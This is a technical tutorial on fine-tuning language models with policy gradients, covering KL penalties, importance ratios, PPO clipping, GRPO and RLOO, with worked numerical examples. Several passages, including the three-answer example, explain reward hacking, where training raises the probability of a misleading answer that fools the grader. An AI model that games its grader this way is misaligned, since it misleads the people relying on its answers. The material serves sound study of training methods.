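# Fine-tuning language models with policy gradients: the KL penalty to a reference model, and on-policy versus off-policy training

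## Background: a language model as a policy

In the basic form of policy-gradient fine-tuning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on what it did, without being shown correct answers. Many developers add a penalty, based on a quantity called KL divergence, that grows as the model moves away from its original version. The result also depends on whether the training text came from the current model, an older copy of it, another model or a person.

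### Tokens, completions and log-probabilities

A language model represents text as tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The tokens after the prompt are the *completion*.

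To get the probability of a whole completion, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Say a completion has three tokens, the last being the end marker, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The completion then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30, which is the natural logarithm of 0.1. In symbols, with x for the prompt, y for the completion and y_t for its token number t:

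log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Training code works with the sum of log-probabilities partly to avoid rounding errors. If 2,000 tokens each have probability 0.5, their joint probability is about 10⁻⁶⁰², which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, while the log-probability is −1,386. The gradient of a sum is also the sum of the gradients, so the code can compute the gradient for a long completion token by token. A very negative log-probability is not a sign of a bad answer, because long completions nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones.

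In RL, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat the language model as the policy, the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the model, which is unusual in RL. The reward is typically zero for every token until the completion ends. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that many implementations instead treat the entire completion as one action, which makes the policy π a probability distribution over completions of a prompt. When an agent calls tools, the tool output becomes part of the text, but the model did not write it, so its tokens are left out of the sum of token log-probabilities.

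### The stages of training

Pre-training first produces a *base model* by raising the log-probability of each next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses the same kind of objective on different data. Developers collect prompts with good responses and raise the log-probability of the response tokens only. Both stages need a target text, but RL does not. The grader may only score the finished answer, and the optimiser has to convert that score into changes in token probabilities.

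Developers describe the roles of the training stages in similar terms. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the earlier stages gave its model MAI-Thinking-1 broad knowledge and predictive competence, but left open how it should behave, handle long tasks or use computation while answering. The RL stage then trained the model to reason and respond. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL at Anthropic as the second stage of training, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

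The order of the training stages varies, and some can be skipped. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 followed what became the standard recipe: SFT on human demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then RL against that reward model. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT, to produce R1-Zero, which it used to seed the reasoning behaviour of its main model, R1. R1 itself went through SFT, RL, a second round of SFT on selected completions, and RL again. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, adds a "mid-training" stage between pre-training and RL. This stage mixes high-quality text with written-out reasoning, and it overlaps so much with SFT that it is unclear whether a pure base model still exists.

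Everything after pre-training is called *post-training*, and RL has become a very large part of it. According to Lambert, RL used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1, more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection's Beam (October 2026), and roughly 4 times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026). The last ratio relies on an estimated GPU count. Lambert's lecture also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL together grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, though the estimate does not separate RL from the rest of post-training.

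### Where the reward comes from

A *reward* is the number a grader gives to a completion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the grader is itself a trained model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* to those choices, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

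P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The formula uses only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

Automatic checkers apply a rule, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, running generated code against unit tests, or matching a response against a required format. Practitioners call training with these checkers reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* (RLVR). There are also intermediate arrangements. Yang and colleagues list language models that act directly as judges, and *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, whereas most graders score only the outcome.

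The two main kinds of grader, reward models and checkers, fail in different ways. A reward model is estimated from a finite set of comparisons, so its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike anything the annotators compared. A checker has no such estimation error, but it tests only what its rule covers, so wrong code can pass weak tests. With either grader, training can raise the probability of completions that score well through a shortcut the designers did not intend. This is called *reward hacking*.

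### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(outcome) × ln( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of the log-ratio ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, even though individual terms in the sum can be negative.

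Take a prompt with only two possible completions, "yes" and "no". The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model from which the penalty measures distance, and here it gives each answer probability 0.5. The tuned model π gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Averaging over what the tuned model writes gives the *reverse KL*:

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Averaging over what the reference writes gives the *forward KL*:

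KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The gap widens as the tuned model becomes more certain.

| Tuned model: "yes" / "no" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 | infinite |

In the last row, the tuned model no longer writes "no". The reverse KL averages over the tuned model's answers, so "no" contributes nothing and the total is only ln 2, about 0.69. The forward KL averages over the reference's answers, half of which the tuned model can no longer produce, so it is infinite. The reverse KL can also be infinite, if the tuned model sometimes writes an answer to which the reference gives probability zero. RL fine-tuning usually uses the reverse KL as its penalty, multiplying it by a coefficient β and subtracting it from the reward, which keeps the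 policy near its starting point.

Whether a KL of 0.37 nats is large depends on the length of the completion. The KL between two distributions over whole completions is the sum of the tokens' expected contributions, so 0.37 nats is a marked change for a single yes-or-no token but averages less than a thousandth of a nat per token over a 500-token essay.

### The current policy, the sampler and the reference

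A training run may involve three sets of token probabilities for the same text, and the notation makes them easy to mix up.

| | What it is | When it changes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, π | The model in training | At every update | Receives the gradient |
| Sampler, μ | Whatever produced the training text | When fresh text comes from a newer copy or another source | Denominator of the importance ratio π/μ |
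| Reference, π_ref | Usually a frozen copy of the starting model | Usually never | Denominator of the log-ratio in the KL penalty |

The *importance ratio* is a weight that lets text from the sampler be used as if it came from the current policy. Lambert counts four networks in a run of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference, and a value model that estimates future reward. The count excludes the sampler, which in PPO is an earlier state of the policy. The loss uses the sampler only for the probabilities it gave to the tokens it generated.

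Suppose the policy π gives some token probability 0.30, the sampler μ gave it 0.25, and the reference π_ref gives it 0.10. The importance ratio is π/μ = 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. A program that mistakenly divides by the reference probability gets 3, which gives the token 2.5 times its proper weight. Using the sampler in place of the reference in the KL penalty is harder to notice. The token's log-ratio is ln 3 = 1.10 against the reference but only ln 1.2 = 0.18 against the sampler, and the latter returns to about zero whenever the sampler is replaced with a new copy of the policy. The penalty can therefore stay close to zero throughout a run while the policy drifts arbitrarily far from where it began. Neither mistake is visible at the first update of a typical run, because all three models have the same weights and every ratio equals 1.

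### On-policy and off-policy

Training is *on-policy* when the current version of the model wrote the completions, and *off-policy* otherwise. The terms describe the source of the text and not the loss, so they are not synonyms for RL and SFT. For example, developers can run SFT on a model's own selected answers, and they can give rewards to text that people wrote.

Data can be more or less off-policy. Text from a copy of the model a few updates old is the closest to on-policy, and most RL runs contain some. If a trainer draws 512 completions and splits them into four batches with one update each, only the first batch is strictly on-policy. By the fourth, the policy is three updates ahead of the model that generated the text. The term "on-policy" is often used more loosely than this. Lambert says PPO and its relatives learn from on-policy data because they use recent samples and discard them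 soon afterwards, unlike older RL methods that store experience in a replay buffer and reuse it much later.

Text from another model, such as a stronger model's worked solutions, is usually further off-policy than text from an earlier copy of the policy, and human text is usually further still. Human text is also harder to use because the importance ratio requires μ(y), the probability that a person would have written the answer y, which nobody knows. This ranking is only a rule of thumb, because the distance depends on how much the source's probability distribution differs from the policy's. A closely related model may match the policy better than a copy of the policy from early in a long training run.

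### A running example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, B and C. A is vague and useless, B is correct, and C is misleading but has features that the grader overrates.

| Answer | Reference probability | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | −1 |

The reference model's average measured reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35, and its average true quality is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.20. The grader scores A and B correctly but scores C too high, and the reference model produces C 5% of the time. Training uses only the measured rewards. We use the true quality in the last column to judge the outcome, but in a real run we would have it for at most a sample of answers.

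## Turning expected reward into a loss that can be differentiated

Policy-gradient training tries to raise the *expected reward*, which is the average reward over everything the model might write, counting each completion in proportion to its probability. For a single prompt,

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y)

where θ stands for the model's weights, r(y) is the reward of completion y, and the sum runs over all possible completions. An optimiser needs the gradient ∇J, the list of rates at which J changes as each weight changes. Training software normally gets gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule step by step from the output back to the weights. With generated text, the chain breaks where the software draws a token. A tiny change in the weights almost always leaves the drawn text as it was, and occasionally swaps one token for another, so the derivative of the text is either zero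 or undefined. Many graders have no usable slope either, since a unit test only returns pass or fail.

J changes smoothly with the weights because the probabilities do, but the sum over completions has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible completions of 500 tokens, so we have to estimate ∇J from only a few sampled completions.

### The log-derivative identity

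The rewards do not depend on the weights, so the gradient passes through the sum and acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y) r(y)

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, explains why sampling cannot estimate this expression as it stands: we can draw completions from π, but not from ∇π, which is not a probability distribution. (Its entries sum to zero, and some are negative.) The chain rule for logarithms gives a way round:

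∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y)

Substituting this into the sum puts π back in front as a weight, and a sum weighted by π is an average over completions drawn from π:

∇J = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

To estimate ∇J, we sample completions from the model, multiply each one's ∇log π(y) by its reward, and take the mean. We don't also multiply by π(y), because likely completions already appear more often in the batch. Because log π(y) is a sum over tokens, the reward for the whole completion multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

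Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, list the conditions under which this estimator works. The samples can be discrete, the reward can be discontinuous, and the method needs only the reward's value. However, its variance tends to be higher than that of methods that differentiate through the reward, and it often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables, which is a concern when an answer has thousands of tokens.

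Ronald Williams published the estimator in 1992 as REINFORCE. Lambert explains that "offset reinforcement" in the acronym stands for the reward minus a baseline. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE to train recurrent networks directly on translation and summarisation scores, starting from networks already trained to predict text.

### The surrogate loss

Automatic differentiation needs a function to differentiate, so programmers write one whose gradient is the estimate above. For N sampled completions it is

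L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i A_i log π_θ(y_i)

A_i is the *advantage*, the completion's reward minus a baseline, which is usually the average reward for that prompt. The baseline can be zero for now. L has a minus sign because optimisers minimise. The code must treat A_i as a fixed number, so that gradients flow only through log π. Differentiating then gives −(1/N) Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i), which estimates −∇J. L is called a *surrogate loss* because it replaces J only for computing the gradient.

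The value of the loss does not show how well the policy is doing. In the three-answer example, with raw rewards and no baseline, the expected loss at the reference probabilities is −(0.25 × 1 × ln 0.25 + 0.05 × 2 × ln 0.05) = 0.65. If the policy degenerates until it always writes the useless answer A, then log π(A) = 0 and the reward is 0, so the loss falls from 0.65 to 0 while the expected reward also falls, from 0.35 to 0. A policy that always writes C also has a loss of 0, but its expected reward is 2.

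On a fixed batch, the loss can keep falling without the policy improving. If a sampled completion has a negative advantage, lowering its probability towards zero sends the loss to minus infinity, wherever the freed probability goes. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory RL course, warns that performance usually collapses when this happens, and concludes: "The loss function means nothing." The link to expected reward holds only at the weights that generated the batch, so it is gone after the first step. Unlike in pre-training and SFT, a falling loss curve is therefore no evidence of progress, which is better measured by the average reward of fresh completions.

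### Why a baseline is harmless, and what it buys

Let b be any number that does not depend on which completion the model happened to write. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

E_{y∼π}[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b Σ_y ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero. We can therefore subtract a constant b from every reward without changing the expected gradient, and b can differ between prompts.

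The noise does change, as the three-answer example shows. Suppose the model holds one adjustable score, or *logit*, for each answer, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. When the model writes answer y, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of answer j is 1 − π(j) if j = y, and −π(j) otherwise. Averaging over the answers gives an expected gradient on logit j of

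π(j) × (r(j) − average reward)

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.245 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.1625 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.0825 |

B's logit rises about twice as fast as C's, although C has the higher reward, because the model writes C only one time in twenty. When it writes C, the push on C's logit is 1.65 × 0.95 = 1.57, compared with 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49 for B's logit when it writes B. But 66% of the time, a batch of eight samples contains no C.

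That rarity protects the policy at first. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the probabilities to 0.611, 0.328 and 0.061. Expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.45, and true quality from 0.20 to 0.27. But B's advantage is 1 minus the expected reward, so it turns negative once the expected reward passes 1. Further training then moves probability from B, the correct answer, to the answer that fools the grader.

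Subtracting the average reward of 0.35 as a baseline reduces the variance of the single-sample gradient estimate, summed over the three logits, from 0.46 to 0.23. Adding 10 to every reward only shifts the arbitrary zero point, but it raises the variance to 53 if there is no baseline. The variance stays at 0.23 if the new average reward is the baseline.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. For on-policy samples, this is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each completion's gradient, and it reduces to the plain average when all gradients are about the same size. In the example, the gradients differ in size because writing A, already the most likely completion, barely changes the logits. The optimal baseline is 0.92, which cuts the variance to 0.085. Most training code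 still uses the plain average because it doesn't require gradient sizes for individual completions.

### Importance ratios and reusing a batch

Generating text is expensive, so developers like to take several optimiser steps on each batch. After one step, however, the completions no longer come from the current policy. The correction multiplies and divides by the sampler's probability:

E_{y∼π}[ f(y) ] = Σ_y π(y) f(y) = Σ_y μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × f(y) = E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y)/μ(y)) f(y) ]

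This *importance-ratio identity* holds for any quantity f, provided the sampler gives nonzero probability to every answer the policy can write. After the gradient step in the example above, the new policy's probabilities are 0.873, 1.313 and 1.212 times the reference's. Weighting the rewards of text drawn from the reference by these ratios gives 0.25 × 1.313 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.212 × 2 = 0.45, which is the new policy's expected reward.

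Applying the identity to the advantage gives a second surrogate loss, minus the mean of ρA, where ρ = π(y)/μ(y). The code stores μ(y) as a plain number when the text is generated, so the gradient of ρ is ρ∇log π(y). When the policy and sampler are the same, ρ = 1 and this loss has the same gradient as the log-probability form. The gradient of ρ is generally not zero even then, because changing the policy's parameters changes π(y) but not the stored μ(y). With the average reward as baseline, the expected loss at the reference probabilities is 0 for this version and 0.39 for the log-probability version. Their gradients are still equal, which is another reason to ignore the loss value.

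The exact ratio for a completion is the product of its token ratios, which has high variance for long texts. PPO and most methods based on it therefore use a separate ratio for each token. This gives the right gradient at the first update but is approximate after that, because it does not correct for how likely the current policy was to produce the preceding tokens.

### PPO's clipping, case by case

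If nothing restrains the ratio, repeated steps on one batch can carry the policy a long way on thin evidence. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit this by maximising, for each sampled action,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The width ε is typically 0.2, which is also the default in verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the documentation of a widely used training library. With ε = 0.2 there are six cases:

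| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the token's probability | Gradient raises it | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the token's probability | Gradient lowers it |

The gradient vanishes only where the token's probability has already moved in the desired direction and past the edge of the range. If a good token has become less likely, the minimum ensures that it still gets its full gradient. With clipping alone, a good token at ρ = 0.7 would get no gradient and stay there. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

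For a bad token with ρ above 1.2, the gradient grows with ρ, so one token at ρ = 10 can dominate an update. Some implementations, including verl, therefore add another cap on ρ for bad tokens, set to 3 by default according to Lambert.

Schulman and Wolski's team compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With no restraint, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. A KL penalty, which measured distance from the policy that generated the data rather than from a frozen reference model, scored at most 0.74. The results support restraining repeated updates, but they are weak evidence about the best ε for a language model because the policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units.

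Clipping never acts on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is then 1. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that a large first gradient can take the policy far from the sampler before any clipping happens. The objective is also flat in the clipped region, so it provides no gradient there to pull the policy back.

A token's ratio can keep moving away from 1 after clipping has removed the token's gradient, because all tokens share the same weights. In the three-answer example, B and C have positive advantages, and after the first step their ratios are 1.31 and 1.21. Both are above the clipping limit of 1.2, so they get no gradient. A has a negative advantage and its ratio of 0.87 is still in range, so a second step on the same data lowers its probability. The three probabilities sum to 1, so lowering A's raises the other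 two, and B's ratio climbs to 1.44 and C's to 1.26.

Wang and colleagues proved the general version of this and found that its condition held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. With a nominal upper limit of 1.2, they saw ratios above 4 on almost all tasks. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports a similar spread on a simulated walking robot, from 0.007 to 4.48 with ε = 0.1. Wang and colleagues also showed that keeping ratios inside the range does not bound the KL divergence. If a batch contains only A, a policy with probabilities 0.70, 0 and 0.30 has a ratio of 1 on every sample. But it gives the correct answer zero probability, so the KL divergence of the sampler from that policy is infinite.

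All these measurements come from small control networks, and a language model trained with a low learning rate may drift much less. But the mechanism does not depend on network size, so it is safer to measure the drift than to assume that ε limits it. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of the same introductory course, describes a simple safeguard, which is to stop updating on a batch once the mean KL divergence between the new and old policies passes a threshold.

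Clipping also limits exploration, because it holds rare tokens, which may begin a new line of reasoning, to tiny gains in probability. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training the open model Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems, illustrates this with ε = 0.2. A token of probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token of probability 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, so clipping doesn't stop the second token's probability from approaching 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) instead keeps a bounded gradient for tokens outside the clipping range.

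With only one update per batch, none of this arises, and the clipped objective is plain REINFORCE in different notation. Lambert says one to four updates per batch are common, and *DAPO* used sixteen.

### Choosing the advantage

The named methods differ mostly in their baseline. Plain REINFORCE can use the average reward of the batch or a moving average. PPO uses a value model, usually another copy of the language model. The value model makes a new estimate at each point in the text, so every token can have a different advantage, but this requires training a second large network and keeping it in memory.

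Two cheaper methods sample several completions of the same prompt and compare them with each other, giving every token in a completion the same advantage. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes as baseline the average reward of the *other* completions. A completion's own reward never enters its baseline, so the baseline does not depend on the sample it is applied to, and the gradient estimate remains unbiased. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

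A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO combines this with PPO's clipping and, in its original form, a KL term in the loss. Suppose the three-answer prompt yields the four samples A, A, B and C.

| Sample | Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
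| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

RLOO's numbers are the fourth column multiplied by 4/3. For K samples the factor is K/(K − 1), so including a completion's own reward in the mean only shrinks the gradient slightly, and a small increase in the learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor differs between prompts. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with a reward of 0 or 1. If 8 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles each correct answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the division roughly quadruples that answer's advantage, from 0.94 to 3.87. The division therefore gives more weight to prompts where nearly all attempts get the same reward. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping it in a 2025 variant called Dr.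 GRPO. Lambert notes the drawback of dropping it, which is that a hard problem with a single success may be where the model has most to learn. But the division doesn't favour only hard problems, because it also magnifies the one failure on a problem that the model almost always solves.

When all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This becomes common as the model improves. *DAPO* discards such prompts and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any single change *DAPO* made to ordinary GRPO, which scored 30. *DAPO* added the changes one after another, so each gain depends on the changes already in place.

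Developers can mix these parts freely. verl offers RLOO, GRPO and value-model advantages as options for a single setting, and *Long-MDR* (October 2026), a paper on research agents that handle text and images, combines leave-one-out advantages with PPO's clipping and makes two updates per batch. The choice depends mainly on whether sampling several answers to each prompt takes less compute than training a value model. It usually does when the task is a single answer to a short prompt, but the two are closer for long tasks with tools, where each attempt takes a lot of compute.

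### Averaging over tokens and long answers

The derivation gives each completion a *sum* of token gradients, with no division by length. Implementations usually average somewhere, and where they do so decides how much a token in a long answer counts. Here are the weights for a batch of two completions, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000:

| Averaging | Each token of the 100-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer |
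|---|---|---|
| Per completion, then over completions (original GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Over all tokens in the batch (*DAPO*) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Sum, divided by a fixed 1,000-token limit (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Under per-completion averaging, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets, so rambling reduces the penalty per token. Among correct answers, the averaging favours short ones, whose tokens each get a stronger push. *DAPO* reports that, as expected, per-completion averaging failed to suppress very long samples, which often contained gibberish and repetition, and that both length and entropy grew. Switching to an average over all tokens added only one point on AIME, from 41 to 42, but made training more stable.

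Dividing by a fixed constant is closest to the derivation because it rescales the whole gradient without changing its direction. Averaging over all tokens weights tokens within a batch equally, but the divisor changes with the total length of each batch. Code that splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients can undo either scheme, because it may average each piece separately. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long answers.

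### Warning signs in the logs

Since the loss is uninformative, people who run these jobs watch other numbers next to the average reward.

The *clip fraction* is the share of tokens for which clipping has removed the gradient. It should be zero on the first update from a batch. A nonzero value there means that the stored probabilities differ from those the training code computes for the same weights, either because of a bug or because separate software generated the text. If the fraction climbs over later updates, this suggests that the steps are too large or that there are too many of them for one batch. A low clip fraction doesn't rule out a harmful update, because the first step can change the policy too much without being clipped.

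*Entropy*, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the model's choices are. It is 0.75 nats for the three reference probabilities and 0 for a policy that always gives the same answer. Entropy normally falls somewhat as a model becomes surer of correct answers. In *DAPO*'s first runs with ordinary GRPO, it fell fast, and the samples for some prompts became nearly identical, which leaves little to compare within a group. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher, and the AIME score went from 36 to 38 at that step in the sequence of additions. Rising entropy can also be a bad sign, because the text may be turning into noise.

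*Length* needs to be read with the reward. Answers that grow longer as scores improve may reflect useful reasoning, but longer answers without better scores suggest padding or the averaging problem above. The share of completions that hit the length limit is worth logging separately. By default, *DAPO*'s code gave cut-off answers a low reward, so sound reasoning counted as a failure if it exceeded the limit. Leaving those answers out of the loss raised the AIME score from 30 to 36.

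## Adding a KL penalty: what the penalised objective asks for

If reward is all that counts, training on the three-answer prompt ends with a model that always writes C, the answer that fools the grader. With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β, measured in reward per nat, sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. With β = 0.5, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point. Over many prompts, the objective is the average of each prompt's expected reward minus β times its divergence.

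### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises J_β has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one sum, and taking −β outside gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total. Dividing by Z turns them into a probability distribution,

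π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Lambert gives the same derivation in a textbook chapter on regularisation, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the formula for π* to train on preference pairs without RL.

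Since π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive factor, an answer that the reference never gives stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real language models give almost every text some probability, but tiny probabilities have a similar effect. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference needs a reward 13.8β higher to be equally likely under π*. Because the factor is positive, every answer the reference can give also keeps some probability under π*, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out.

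For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The log-odds between two responses shift from their value under the reference model by the reward gap divided by β. If a model can phrase a correct answer in ten ways and all ten earn the same reward, their relative frequencies stay the same as in the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

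In the three-answer example with β = 1, the multipliers are 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 7.39 for C. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total of 1.75 gives the third row below.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
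| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

As β falls, the probability of C always rises, while that of B rises at first and then falls. The penalty slows the shift towards C, but it does not depend on whether the reward is deserved. At β = 1, the average true quality is already slightly below the reference model's.

Training stops at π* because every answer there has the same *penalised reward*, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so every advantage is zero. At β = 1 the penalised reward is 0.56 for all three answers. C's reward of 2 is reduced by 1.44 because C has become about four times as likely as under the reference model, while A's reward of 0 is raised by 0.56 because A has become less likely. If the policy overshoots to the β = 0.5 row while β is still 1, the penalised rewards become 1.66 for A, 0.66 for B and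 −0.34 for C, and the gradient lowers C's probability again.

### The penalty token by token

Like the log-probability, the log-ratio in the penalty is a sum over tokens:

ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) )

Suppose B and C both begin with the token "Yes", and A begins with "Perhaps". The reference writes "Yes" with probability 0.30 and then continues to B five times out of six. In the best policy for β = 1, "Yes" has probability 0.60 and B follows it 65% of the time. The log-ratios are:

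| Answer | First token | Rest of the answer | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| B | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.44 |

Averaging the last column over the tuned policy's answers gives the KL of 0.25 nats, of which 0.19 comes from the first token.

Applying the penalty token by token does not make the tokens independent, because the reward arrives only at the end. "Yes" has no reward of its own, and its probability doubles because of the answers it leads to. In general, π* multiplies the reference probability of a token by the average of e^(r/β) over all the continuations the reference might write, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

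### From melodies to InstructGPT

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took this objective from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They froze one copy as the reference and tuned another with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating notes too often. These rules only partly describe a good tune, so the rest had to come from the frozen network. After tuning, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen network assigned its notes about the same probability as random choices among the 38 options.

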